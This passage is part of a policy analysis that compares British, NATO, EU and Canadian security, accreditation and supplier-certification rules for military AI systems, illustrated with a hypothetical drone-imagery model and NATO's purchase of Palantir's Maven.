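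| DEFCON 658 | Revised since the October 2022 edition | Suppliers whose contracts include it |
| Defence Cyber Certification | Launched May 2025 | Suppliers whose contracts require it |
| AI Cyber Security Code of Practice | 31 January 2025 | Nobody, unless a contract or policy requires it |

### Secure by Design and the owner of the risk

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) used to accredit a system towards the end of its development. *Secure by Design* (2023), an MOD blog post of 30 May, announced that the ministry was stopping this because projects often added security only late in development. The MOD's *Secure by Design Requirements* (2023), published in July, apply to networks, software, platforms and weapons from the first definition of a system to its disposal.

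The senior responsible owner (SRO), who is in charge of the programme, is accountable for its security throughout its life. The SRO sets a risk appetite, which is the amount of cyber risk the programme may accept within MOD's limits. The delivery team leader must appoint and fund a security lead. When the system enters service, a capability owner takes over its operation and its security plan.

The main evidence is a risk register. For each risk, the team records a named owner and the controls that reduce it. The team also marks the risks that will pass to the capability owner. For the imagery system, one entry might be theft of the model's weights. The security lead must review the risks with the team leader at least every three months.

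The Ministry of Defence (MOD) checks this work in three stages, which it calls lines of defence. The team first assesses itself using the Cyber Activity and Assurance Tracker, which MOD's *Assess your risk* page describes as a tool for managing security work and producing maturity reports. A cyber security assessor, the role that replaced the accreditor, then makes an independent assessment. Internal auditors can also examine the register, partly to find weaknesses that several systems share.

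MOD has each team assess its risks and then pick a suitable framework, which can be NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue. In the United States, the Committee on National Security Systems instead gives teams a fixed starting list of controls from the same catalogue. MOD's approach makes it easier to leave out irrelevant controls, but a team that fails to think of a threat has no baseline to check against.

### How this differs from an authorising official's decision

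Before a system handles Ministry of Defence (MOD) data, and again before it goes live, the team leader must show the senior responsible owner (SRO) and the assessor that its risks are within the agreed appetite. This is similar to the American requirement for an authorisation to operate, signed by an official who formally accepts the system's risk. The main difference is that the SRO is also responsible for delivering the programme.

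That gives the SRO more power to fix problems. If the imagery system's cloud software could not enforce two-person approval for exporting the weights, the SRO could pay for a better product or delay the launch. An American authorising official could refuse permission or attach conditions, but would usually need someone else to fund a fix. Continuous ownership also suits a model that the team retrains every month, much as a continuous authorisation would.

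The disadvantage is that an SRO whose programme is late has a reason to accept too much risk. The assessor is independent, but the 2023 requirements do not explicitly give the assessor power to stop a launch. An authorising official can also come under pressure, but must still make and sign a separate decision.

The British approach also gives other organisations less to rely on. The technology supplier Logiq notes that a statement of assurance from MOD's tracker is neither an accreditation nor a security certificate. A naval unit that wanted to reuse the imagery system would have to read the evidence behind the statement. A careful American official would read the evidence too, but would start from a written decision that states any conditions.

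An SRO could get some of the benefit of a formal decision by agreeing with the assessor in advance on which changes need a fresh review.

### What JSP 936 requires of AI

Joint Service Publication 936 is the Ministry of Defence's (MOD's) main policy on AI. Its first part, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), is a directive that uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for recommended practice. The second part gives guidance on how to comply and is not generally available to the public. MOD promised to review the publication at least every two years, so teams may want to check for a newer version.

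The directive covers software that detects and recognises objects for intelligence and surveillance, so it would clearly apply to the imagery model. It does not cover common office tools, such as Microsoft's Copilot, if their output carries little risk.

Each major MOD organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO), who makes sure that its AI projects have proper ethical assurance. The organisation's board sends an annual statement of assurance to the second permanent secretary, one of MOD's most senior civil servants. Approval of a project depends on its ethical risk:

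| Remaining ethical risk | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Minor or moderate | The organisation itself |
| Major | A committee for the whole of defence |
| Severe or critical | The second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, ministers |

The imagery team would therefore answer to the SRO for security and also have to tell the RAISO about the project if its risk were medium or high. These duties overlap because MOD counts security as part of the ethical principle of reliability. Poisoned training data would belong in both assessments, and the team should use the same evidence for each.

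The directive is more specific about attacks on models than the American control baseline is. Teams must analyse whether an adversary could use misleading input to make the AI give a wrong answer, as with the painted truck. They must also consider poisoned data and tell the risk owner about any known vulnerabilities that remain. If adversaries can reasonably be expected to push the system outside its intended operating conditions, the team's assurance work must cover how it behaves there.

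Other requirements cover the data and the finished model:

- Teams must record where data came from, starting at the point of collection.
- They must keep separate data for training, for testing during development and for final verification.
- After an update, they must test old behaviour as well as new behaviour.
- A model developed with classified data must have at least the same classification as that data.

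The last rule would determine how to handle model weights retrained on secret frames. Kressel and colleagues gave American teams similar advice in SAFE-AI, but the MOD makes it compulsory. The provenance rule would not expose the bribed employee at the labelling firm, and accurate labelling is only a recommendation (a "should") in the directive.

A "must" in JSP 936 can be less strict in practice than it looks. The MOD doesn't set a minimum number of adversarial tests or a pass mark, and leaves risk owners to judge whether the evidence is adequate. The directive's cover note describes it as, in many ways, "the aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

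### The Cyber Security Model for suppliers

The Cyber Security Model determines how well a supplier has to protect its own organisation. The Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security Model* page sets out the process:

1. The MOD delivery team completes an online risk assessment, which gives the contract a cyber risk profile.
2. Each bidder answers a questionnaire about its security, and the online tool scores it immediately.
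3. A bidder that falls short submits a cyber improvement plan with dates for fixing the gaps or reasons why it can't.
4. MOD considers the score or the plan when it chooses a supplier, and any agreed plan becomes part of the contract.
5. The supplier answers the questionnaire again each year.

There are four profiles. Defence Standard 05-138, published as the Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Security Standard for Suppliers* (2024), lists the controls for each:

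| Profile | Assessed cyber risk | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Level 0, Basic | Very low | 3 |
| Level 1, Foundational | Low to moderate | 101 |
| Level 2, Advanced | High | 138 |
| Level 3, Expert | Substantial | 143 |

The largest increase in requirements is from Level 0 to Level 1. All levels require Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate in basic security. Level 2 adds Cyber Essentials Plus, which involves technical testing. It also adds a requirement for multi-factor authentication on critical or sensitive systems.

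Version 4 of the model covers the resilience of the whole company, whereas Version 3 concentrated on protecting information that could identify MOD's activities, capabilities or staff. In March 2026, the Ministry of Defence's *Update to DEFSTAN 05-138 (Issue 4) covering narrative* (2026) clarified that the standard applies to "business-critical operations", those whose loss or compromise would seriously harm the supplier's ability to operate. Each supplier decides which of its operations qualify and must justify the choice.

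This wording could leave out important AI systems. A large company could argue that one project's training cluster is not business-critical, because the company might carry on almost normally after an intruder copied the weights from it. The theft could still do great harm to the armed forces. A buyer should name the training cluster in the contract's own security requirements, which apply in addition to the standard.

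### DEFCON 658 and certification

The Ministry of Defence's *DEFCON 658* (2022) is the standard contract condition that requires suppliers to follow the model. Suppliers must report a known or suspected cyber incident "immediately in writing", while an American defence contractor has 72 hours. They must keep compliance records for six years after the contract ends. MOD may audit a supplier once a year and again after an incident, and the supplier pays MOD's reasonable costs if the audit finds a material breach. MOD has revised the condition since 2022, so suppliers should read the edition in their own contract.

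Suppliers must pass equivalent terms down to relevant subcontractors. In the 2022 edition, a main contractor is not in breach if it reasonably relied on the self-certification of a subcontractor that broke the rules. This is fair to honest contractors, but gives them less reason to check their subcontractors' claims.

Defence Cyber Certification adds an outside check. Certificates match the four levels and require an annual attestation and full recertification every three years, according to the Ministry of Defence (MOD)'s *One Year of Defence Cyber Certification* (2026). The company IASME runs the scheme through a network of assessors. MOD expects to require certificates more often, while the United States has suspended its move to outside assessments under CMMC.

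MOD buyers must accept a certificate at or above the contract's level as proof that the supplier has the required controls, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Use of Defence Cyber Certification (DCC) as assurance of control requirements* (2026). For now, the supplier must still complete the full questionnaire in the online tool.

MOD has asked all its industry partners to reach Level 0 by 31 December 2026. Logiq (2026) noted in August that IASME still described certification as not mandatory, so the request was not yet a contractual requirement for every supplier. A company without a certificate on 1 January 2027 will not automatically be in breach but may find it harder to bid.

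Companies can reuse some evidence from other standards. The Ministry of Defence's *Mapping document* compares Defence Standard 05-138 with several of them, including Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171. American defence contractors work to Revision 2, so those that also supply MOD should check how the two revisions differ before reusing their answers.

### A likely profile for the imagery contractor

Suppose MOD bought the imagery system from a British company that trained the model on drone pictures marked OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, a marking for government information that needs extra care but is below SECRET. Level 2 seems the most likely profile, because the company would hold both the pictures and the weights. MOD would set the level based on its risk assessment, and Level 3 would be easier to justify if MOD expected a foreign intelligence service to target the company.

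Choosing Level 3 over Level 2 would add only five controls, including one on gathering threat intelligence. Assigning Level 1 by mistake would matter more, because the contractor would have to meet 37 fewer controls than at Level 2. A Level 1 certificate would not satisfy a Level 2 contract, so a company with only a Level 1 certificate would need an improvement plan.

The contractor would then complete a risk assessment for the firm that labels its pictures. If the result were Level 1, the firm, even if small, would have to meet 101 controls or agree on an improvement plan visible to MOD's delivery team. The contractor could reduce that burden by letting the labellers work on its own secured computers, though the firm would still need the profile the assessment produced.

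More rules apply to the work on secret frames. The Ministry of Defence's *Security Aspects Letters and Contractual Security Conditions* (2026) requires a letter that lists what is classified in the contract and at what level. The supplier must sign an acknowledgement before work begins. Contracts that involve disclosing SECRET material to a British supplier also include DEFCON 659A, which applies the government's security standard.

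The letter should list the model's weights separately from the pictures. MOD uses the example of a radio that needs no classification itself but works on a secret frequency. Similarly, the imagery software could be unclassified while its weights are SECRET because the team trained them on secret frames. MOD must review the letter at least once a year and whenever it amends the contract, but retraining could change the classification sooner. The team should check the letter before training the model on new data.

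### The AI code and its ETSI standard

Defence Standard 05-138 covers the security of the supplier's organisation, while the British government's AI Cyber Security Code of Practice covers the security of the AI itself. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the code in January 2025. Its 13 principles run from secure design to the disposal of data and models, and include protecting the supply chain, documenting data and models, testing before release and monitoring the system's behaviour.

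ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. Both the code and the standard use "shall" for their main requirements, but a company has to meet them only if it has agreed to or another rule requires it.

JSP 936, MOD's directive, requires organisations that develop AI to review the latest government and commercial standards and consider applying them "even where they are optional". The imagery team would therefore have to consider the code, but could decide not to follow it. A contract that cited the ETSI standard would make it binding on the supplier.

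### Evidence on how well the rules work

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) has published little evidence that Secure by Design makes systems harder to attack. Its *Secure by Design* (2025), an account of the first two years, reports "significant progress" but gives no figures for systems assessed, weaknesses fixed or attacks stopped. Comparing test results from before and after the change would be much more useful.

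Available accounts show that teams found the policy hard to apply. In *Secure by Design*, Leach (2025), a senior official in MOD's cyber directorate, acknowledged that the policy had not fully answered users' questions. Many of those users worked in industry and could not open the guidance on MOD's restricted site, so MOD moved it to a public one. MOD's *Secure by Design Problem Book* reports that teams now think about security earlier and more often, but it also describes friction and lists skills as the first problem to solve.

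Combining security with safety was also difficult. According to *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025), no worked examples showed how to integrate safety and human factors with Secure by Design until November 2025. The gap matters for AI because a security measure can create a safety problem. For example, a system that shuts down when it detects suspicious input could leave its operators without help at a dangerous moment.

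The supplier checks were interrupted for longer, about four and a half years. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) paused the annual questionnaires in June 2021 and reinstated them on 3 December 2025 through *Implementation of CSM (v4) and revocation of Interim measures* (2025). During the pause, a supplier could answer the questionnaire when it won a contract and not have to renew its answers. The security duties still applied, but MOD was less likely to notice when a company stopped meeting them.

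It is too early to judge whether certification reduces breaches. The Ministry of Defence announced the first Level 3 certificate, awarded to Lockheed Martin, in July 2026, 14 months after the scheme began. In the ministry's *Building cyber resilience in the UK one step at a time* (2026), the company's security officer, James Shortle, said that deciding what the certificate should cover was complex. He counted more than 300 requirements, each needing several pieces of evidence, although the standard lists 143 controls at Level 3. The assessment probably splits many controls into parts, so smaller companies that budget from the number of controls alone could underestimate the work.

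The UK Defence Journal, citing MOD's 2025 review, reported that every major MOD organisation had appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). These appointments don't show that the models are secure.

In January 2025, the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported that outside assessors had found significant gaps in the cyber resilience of 58 critical government IT systems. It also found that departments were still using at least 228 outdated systems. These figures cover government as a whole and do not measure MOD's performance separately.

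In May 2024, the government disclosed that attackers had entered an armed forces payroll system, run by a contractor, that held data on about 270,000 people. The breach happened while annual supplier questionnaires were suspended, though nobody has shown that a questionnaire would have prevented it. The new supplier standard is dated a week after the disclosure, so the breach is very unlikely to have prompted it.

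In the other breach, in February 2022, a defence official emailed a spreadsheet containing the details of about 18,700 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. The official had legitimate access to the file and apparently did not realise how much it contained. MOD discovered the leak in August 2023, after it had introduced Secure by Design. An engineer could send out a file of model weights just as easily. A technical block on exports without a second person's approval might prevent that, but a quarterly review of the risk register would not.

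## NATO requirements and the defence exemptions in EU law

NATO's 32 members share classified information, and any computer system that handles it must meet the alliance's security rules. Most members also belong to the European Union, which has detailed laws on AI and cybersecurity but exempts most military AI from them. European armed forces therefore depend mainly on NATO's rules, national rules and their own contracts.

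### What binds NATO members

The central text is NATO's *Primary Directive on CIS Security* (2024), which covers communication and information systems (CIS). It is mandatory for NATO bodies, member states and outside organisations that buy, build, run or support systems holding NATO classified information. NATO bodies must also follow it for unclassified information. The German armed forces could run the imagery model on their own images without following the directive, but they would have to follow it as soon as they loaded images marked NATO SECRET.

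The directive has no rules written specifically for AI, but it calls for protection of "information objects", which include any electronic data that contains or represents NATO information. The weights of a model trained on NATO SECRET frames arguably qualify, so a team should classify them at the same level as the frames, as British policy already requires.

Member states have more freedom than NATO's own bodies. NATO encourages them to use a formal process for managing security risk and recommends that they train users every year, but it requires neither. They must still obtain accreditation, the formal approval of a system's security, and approval for each connection between a system that handles NATO classified information and another system.

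The directive allows public cloud hosting for NATO RESTRICTED, the lowest classification, if both the system and the cloud provider meet NATO's requirements. That permission would not let a team send NATO SECRET frames to a model in a public cloud.

### Accreditation and the decision to operate

A NATO authority accredits NATO's systems, and a national authority accredits national systems that handle NATO classified information. If a NATO system falls under several NATO authorities, a joint board usually accredits it instead. The accreditation authority checks that the system complies with NATO policy and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

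A separate operational authority, which represents the users and owns the risk, then formally accepts that risk and authorises the system to operate. Unless the circumstances are exceptional, it may not accept more risk than the accreditation authority considers acceptable. An American authorising official makes both judgements, and a British senior responsible owner also has to deliver the programme. NATO's separation of the roles makes it harder for an impatient user to approve a weak system, but more people have to agree before any system can be used.

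In its older directive on accreditation, from 2015, NATO gives the accreditation authority four options:

| Decision | Effect |
|---|---|
| Full accreditation | The system meets all security requirements, and the approval lasts at most 36 months |
| Interim accreditation | The system may run for a set period, under conditions, while the team meets the remaining requirements |
| Refusal | The authority lists the deficiencies and the corrections it wants |
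| Revocation | The authority withdraws an existing accreditation and lists what must change |

The authority can also approve testing before the system enters service. NATO replaced one section of the 2015 directive in 2024 and planned a new directive on accreditation and auditing, so a project team should ask its authority which text is current.

Under the 2024 directive, a team must assess how each hardware or software change affects security and whether to involve the accreditation authority. It must also plan how to test the change and, when necessary, how to reverse it. A retrained imagery model would be such a change, but neither directive has a specific test for when retraining requires a new accreditation. As with an American authorisation, the team should settle that question before the system enters service.

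Companies that supply NATO's own systems face further checks. The buyer must examine how a company manages risk, secures its supply chain and plans to fix vulnerabilities. A certificate to an international standard can count as evidence if the accreditation authority agrees first, but it cannot replace formal evaluation of the product. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate might therefore help an AI company win a NATO contract, but it would not be enough to get the company's model accredited.

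### Maven, a commercial AI system on NATO's classified network

NATO's purchase of the Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir is the best public example of this process. Maven connects command systems and lets AI models use the systems' combined data. NATO (2026) reports that Maven supports any AI model, including models from the French company Mistral and the American company Meta.

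The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) completed its purchase of Maven on 25 March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). An official told Janes that, for technical reasons, Maven would not be officially tested alongside other systems in that year's interoperability exercise. Janes reported that by March 2026 Maven was already installed at two NATO headquarters, in Belgium and the Netherlands. The accreditation board granted it full accreditation for NATO's classified network in June 2026, and Maven reached full technical capability the same month.

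Before that, the team had obtained authority to operate on the secure network in under six months. In AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026), the team's director, Colonel Arnel David, calls this a record. The sequence looks like an interim accreditation followed by a full one, but NATO has not published the decisions, their conditions or the test results, so outsiders cannot tell whether anyone tested the models against prompt injection or poisoned data.

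If the 36-month limit still applies, Maven will need a new accreditation by June 2029. It may need one much sooner because it is changing quickly. When David spoke, the team had connected 15 systems, and users had built almost 50 applications. He expected hundreds of people to be building software on Maven by the end of the year. Each new connection needs approval, and each new model or application can introduce a weakness that the board did not examine in June.

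NCIA's *NATO Software Factory revalidated as trusted platform for secure digital delivery* (2026) reports that NATO first accredited its software development cloud in 2022 and renewed the accreditation in February 2026. Those dates are more than 36 months apart, so there was probably another renewal or an interim arrangement in between.

People have argued more publicly about who controls Maven than about its technical security. In AFCEA's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, David said that NATO owns the data, hosts the system on its own servers and controls all software updates. In *Palantir versichert Europa*, Seyfferth (2026) reported Palantir's assurance that neither the company nor the US government could switch off NATO's system. Local hosting makes that assurance plausible, but NATO still depends on Palantir and would probably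 need the company to fix any serious flaw in the software.

Accreditation does not oblige any member state to buy Maven. Seyfferth reported that the German armed forces were doing without it, and AFCEA noted that France was testing its own system, Arcadia, while the Dutch lower house wanted an alternative to Palantir within two years. Poland, however, has signed a contract for Maven, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). NATO's accreditation covers only NATO's installation. If Poland's version handles NATO classified information, the Polish authority has to accredit it, though it could save time by examining NATO's evidence.

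### Standardisation agreements

Maven also has to comply with limits that countries place on the information they share. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's head of AI, told AFCEA that a tag on an image can mark it "not for targeting" and keep it out of the software that selects targets. Tagging is safer than relying on an officer to remember the restriction.

Systems from different countries can follow such tags only if they read them in the same way. NATO addresses this through standardisation agreements (STANAGs). STANAG 4774 sets a format for confidentiality labels, and STANAG 4778 specifies how to bind a label to the data it describes. STANAG 4609 covers digital video from drones and other sensors, so it could be relevant to the imagery system.

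Members agree on a standard through NATO, but each country then decides whether to ratify it in full, ratify it with reservations or decline. A country that ratifies it still has to put it into practice through its own orders and purchases. A company normally has to comply only if its contract requires it.

A supplier's claim that its product is "STANAG-compliant" is incomplete. The buyer needs to know which agreement and edition the supplier means, and whether any country using the product has made a reservation.

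### NATO's AI principles and the missing certification standard

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in July 2024. NATO's six principles of responsible use are lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Security comes mainly under reliability, which calls for testing an AI application's safety, security and robustness throughout its life. The principles are political commitments, so they bind a supplier only through a contract.

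On 7 February 2023, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a certification standard that was supposed to make the principles more concrete. According to NATO (2023), the standard would be user-friendly, include quality controls and be complete by the end of that year. It was meant to help industry and institutions keep projects in line with international law and NATO's values. The standard would presumably have covered security because of the reliability principle, but NATO did not commit to specific tests for poisoning, evasion or theft of weights in the announcement.

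NATO does not appear to have published the standard by early December 2026, almost three years after the deadline. A timeline in *NATO Data and AI Policies*, a set of NATO slides from 2024, lists the board's creation in 2022 but no certification standard among the milestones for 2023. In the revised strategy, NATO aimed more broadly for "a growing range of standards, assessment templates, review processes" and the main elements of an alliance-wide testing network, with no obvious point at which a company could get a certificate.

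Even a finished standard would bind only part of the alliance. In a 2022 summary of the board's work, NATO committed its own organisations to comply "once issued", but member states could choose whether to use the board's toolkits. If a supplier advertises "NATO-certified AI", buyers should ask for the certificate and the name of the body that issued it, because the claim may mean only that NATO has accredited a system containing the product.

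### The wording of the EU exemptions

Three EU laws would otherwise cover much of the security of a military AI system. The AI Act regulates AI systems, the Cyber Resilience Act regulates products with digital elements, and the NIS2 Directive regulates organisations in important sectors. Each has its own exemption:

| Law | What is exempt |
|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 2(3) | AI systems marketed, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" |
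| Cyber Resilience Act, Article 2(7) | Products "developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence purposes" and products "specifically designed to process classified information" |
| NIS2 Directive, Article 2(7) | Public bodies that work "in the areas of national security, public security, defence or law enforcement" |

The AI Act's exemption depends on a system's purpose. It applies "where and in so far" as the system serves an exempt purpose, with or without modification, whether a ministry or a private company carries out the activity. The same system can therefore be exempt when an army uses it but regulated when a city does. Article 2(3) also protects member states' powers over national security in general.

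The defence exemption in the Cyber Resilience Act depends on how the manufacturer developed or modified the product, so an ordinary product does not become exempt because a soldier uses it. The manufacturer must still design it securely, fix vulnerabilities and provide security updates. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026.

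NIS2 exempts defence ministries but does not automatically exempt their suppliers. Member states may exempt specific companies' defence work from the duties to manage cyber risk and report incidents. In Germany, for example, the interior ministry can exempt a company at the defence ministry's request if the company meets equivalent requirements. NIS2 would normally cover the imagery system's cloud provider, because cloud computing is one of the directive's sectors.

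In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest. In January 2026 it proposed amending NIS2, largely to simplify compliance. Neither proposal was aimed at the defence exemptions. A supplier planning a civilian or police sale should check the consolidated text of each law for the dates that apply.

### Three cases

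**A model built only for the military.** A German company develops the imagery model for the army and sells it to nobody else. The model is exempt from the AI Act and, as a product developed exclusively for defence, from the Cyber Resilience Act. The company may still fall under NIS2 because of its size and other business. If so, it would have to manage risks to its own networks, including the one that stores the model's weights, unless Germany had exempted it. EU law would not require anyone to test the model with disguised trucks.

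Suppose a company sells civilian software that counts vehicles on roads, and an army buys an unmodified copy to watch supply routes. The army's use is exempt from the AI Act, but the company must still meet any duties that come with its civilian sales. It may have few such duties, because the Act's main security requirements cover only high-risk systems, such as AI used as a safety component in managing road traffic.

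The Cyber Resilience Act would help this army more, because the product remains covered and the company must handle its vulnerabilities. If the company made a version exclusively for the army, that version would be exempt, so the army could lose its legal guarantee of security updates because of a small modification. The contract for a modified version should include the same commitment to updates that the civilian product carries.

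The company now offers the military imagery model to a police force that wants to find stolen lorries. The AI Act applies to that use because police work is not a military purpose. Under the Act's recitals, a military system comes within scope when someone uses it for law enforcement, even temporarily. The company is responsible for compliance because it markets the model for police work. If a police force borrowed the army's copy instead, the force would have to ensure compliance itself.

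The strictest duties might still not apply to the model. The Act lists particular police uses as high-risk, such as evaluating the reliability of evidence and certain kinds of profiling, and spotting lorries alone does not clearly fit any of them. Recognising drivers' faces would very probably make the system high-risk, and doing so live in public places would bring further restrictions.

The Cyber Resilience Act would also apply to a version sold to police, unless the product was specifically designed to process classified information. The police force itself is exempt from NIS2. Documentation could be the company's hardest task, because records of the original training data may be classified. A developer that expects civilian sales should keep an unclassified technical file from the start, or train a separate version on data it can disclose.

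### National rules in Germany and France

The exemptions leave member states responsible for securing their own military systems. In Germany, the main rules for classified information are in the *Verschlusssachenanweisung*, an administrative regulation that binds federal authorities. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) approves important security products, such as encryption devices, for classified use. The armed forces have their own accreditation authority. Companies must follow the rules under Germany's system for protecting classified information in industry and under the security terms of their contracts.

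France relies on General Interministerial Instruction 1300, which covers national defence secrets. Before a system handles classified information, a designated authority must formally recognise and accept the remaining risks. This decision, called *homologation*, is similar to an American authorisation to operate. Someone entrusted with a defence secret who deliberately discloses it can face seven years in prison and a fine of €100,000.

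Both countries would treat an imagery model on a secret network as part of a classified system. The rules would require clearances, encryption and restricted access to protect the weights, and an assessor would examine the surrounding network. The rules do not require a specific test for evasion or poisoning. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published security recommendations for generative AI in 2024, but these are advisory, and the imagery model is not generative.

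EU institutions have similar rules for their own classified information. Guidelines that the Council of the EU agreed in 2012 describe accreditation as compulsory for every system that handles EU classified information electronically, at any classification level. A model used in an EU military operation could therefore need accreditation under EU security rules even though the AI Act does not apply to it. The Council has since replaced the security rules on which the guidelines were based, so a team should work from the current ones.

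### Defence Agency work and funding conditions

The European Defence Agency (EDA), through which EU countries cooperate on military capabilities, has tried to develop a common approach. In May 2025 it published *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, a white paper written with experts from governments, industry and research. The paper covers testing, standards, human factors and ethics, and can help ministries use the same terms when they buy AI together. The agency cannot impose it on member states or suppliers.

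The European Defence Fund, which pays for joint research and development, sets firmer conditions. Recipients must generally be based in the EU or an associated country and free from control by other countries. A foreign-controlled company can take part if its host government approves guarantees, including that no outside state will gain access to classified information. The participating countries must also agree on security instructions for projects that involve classified information.

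Under SAFE, the EU's €150 billion defence loan programme, a supplier must be able to change the design of an AI system without restrictions from a country outside the programme. This condition addresses the fear of a foreign "off switch" more directly than a supplier's assurance does. An ordinary purchase of Palantir's Maven would probably not qualify unless Palantir gave a European company control over the design.

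These conditions protect secrets and keep control in Europe, but they don't prevent a European supplier from delivering a poisoned model. A funding agreement could require adversarial tests as a project deliverable, which would give every participating country evidence for its own accreditation.

### Whether the exemption leaves a gap

Critics of the AI Act's military exemption can point to Article 15, which sets security requirements for high-risk AI. Where appropriate, suppliers must take measures against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality. General control lists handle these attacks badly. A company could therefore have a legal duty to guard against poisoning in an AI system that sorts job applications, but no equivalent EU duty for one that helps choose military targets.

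The usual argument for exempting military AI is that the EU should not regulate it, because national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State" under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. In practice, the AI Act also relies on technical files that civilian regulators can demand, and an army would not want those files to describe its models' weaknesses. Armed forces may also need to change a model during a conflict faster than a civilian compliance process allows.

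The reply is convincing about who should make the rules, but it gives no reason for national rules to omit the attacks in Article 15. Accreditation covers part of the gap, especially the theft of model weights from classified networks. It is weakest against attacks that deceive the model, and for unclassified systems that never handle NATO or EU secrets. The size of the gap is uncertain because countries may have classified AI testing requirements.

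A defence ministry could close much of the gap without new EU legislation. It could copy the list of attacks in Article 15 of the AI Act into its accreditation requirements, keep the test results secret and have its own authority judge them. European standards bodies are writing a cybersecurity standard to support the Act, and a ministry could cite it in contracts once it is finished. Companies that sell to both civilian and military customers could then reuse much of their evidence.

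## Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea, and how allied rules compare

Australia, Japan and South Korea are not NATO members, as Canada is, but all four countries work closely with American forces and have drawn on NIST's publications for their own rules. An AI supplier that moves from one country to another will therefore recognise many of the requirements. It may still have to prove compliance again, because governments can require the same safeguards without accepting each other's checks.

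### Canada's rules for military systems

Canada's main rule is the Department of National Defence's *DAOD 6003-2, Information Technology Security Risk Management* (2014), which is a directive for civilian staff and an order for members of the armed forces. The Director Information Management Security, a central office, selects a control profile, or minimum list of controls, for the system. The operational authority, who is responsible for the work the system supports, adjusts the list in consultation with that office and accepts the remaining risk. As in Britain, the person who accepts the risk also needs the system. Canadian teams start from a list chosen by specialists, whereas British teams pick their own framework.

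A commander on operations abroad could accept the risk of using the imagery model before testers had finished with it, but would have to report the reasons to the central office.

The order does not mention AI, but some of its grounds for reviewing controls could apply when a model changes. Retraining the imagery model on secret frames could lead to a review because the model's information would become more sensitive. A review could also follow if the model began missing more trucks, since its performance would have changed.

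The order follows ITSG-33, the process in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *IT security risk management* (2012). On 31 March 2026 the centre replaced the ITSG-33 control list with its *Security and privacy controls and assurance activities catalogue* (2026), an adaptation of NIST SP 800-53 Revision 5. Canada added guidance based on its own laws and extra controls, numbered from 400 so that they don't overlap with NIST's numbering. It stayed close to the American text partly so it could use CNSS overlays on Canadian national security systems. If CNSS published an overlay for AI, Canada could probably adopt it with little rewriting.

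The catalogue is guidance until the defence department approves a profile or puts controls in a contract. For example, CanadaBuys' *Appendix 9* (2022), part of a tender on the government's purchasing site, made a list of ITSG-33 controls mandatory, including SI-7, the check for unauthorised changes, and SC-101, a Canadian addition. Canadian additions used to be numbered from 100, so suppliers with older contracts may have to match their control numbers to the new catalogue.

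The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) also issued a new medium-impact profile on 1 April. The 2012 series had a profile for SECRET systems, but the centre's list of new publications doesn't include a replacement. A team running the imagery model on a secret network should ask the central office which profile to use.

Canada does not appear to have binding security rules for military AI. *The Department of National Defence and Canadian Armed Forces Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) commits the department to producing a risk framework and lists leaks, cyberattacks and manipulation among the risks, but it contains no controls that an assessor could test.

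### Canadian certificates for suppliers

In April 2026 the Government of Canada (2026) announced that selected defence contracts would require Level 1 of the Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification (CPCSC) from that summer. The other two levels will follow, according to the Government of Canada's *Additional information and support for suppliers about cyber security*:

| Level | Controls | Who assesses | Start |
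|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | The company, every year | Selected contracts from summer 2026 |
| 2 | 98 | An accredited outside body, every three years | Gradually from April 2027 |
| 3 | 200 | The government, every three years | Gradually from April 2027 |

The controls for Level 1 come from the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Protecting specified information in non-Government of Canada systems and organizations* (2025), a version of SP 800-171 with no substantial technical changes. "Specified information", the Canadian counterpart of CUI, is unclassified information that an official identifies in the contract as needing protection. An AI developer should therefore ask for the contract to list the model's weights.

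The Canadian standard is about confidentiality. It leaves out contingency planning, for instance, because that concerns availability, so a certified company could still lose its only copy of a model.

Level 1 covers basic precautions such as individual accounts, security updates and antivirus software. Companies must also decide which systems may handle specified information, and should include AI chatbots in that decision.

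The Government of Canada's *How to meet Level 1 cyber security certification requirements* sets the self-assessment deadline at contract award but, inconsistently, also tells companies to submit proof with their bid. A prepared company can finish the self-assessment in under an hour, so it is safest to do it before bidding.

An earlier Canadian programme offered voluntary certificates to small and medium-sized businesses. Several of the nine officials interviewed for Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Evaluation of the Canadian Program for Cyber Security Certification* (2026) thought that the voluntary approach had not worked. With so few interviews, all with officials, this is informed opinion rather than a measurement. Cost is a concern in Canada too. In consultations in May 2024, 46% of subcontractors planned to spend under $50,000, but 29% of consultants put the cost at $150,000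 to $175,000.

### Australia

The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, publishes the Information Security Manual. The manual combines a list of controls with a six-step process that draws on NIST's guide to the RMF, SP 800-37. An authorising officer decides whether a system may operate, much as in the United States. But the manual has its own controls and numbering, so a supplier cannot just hand over a list of SP 800-53 controls.

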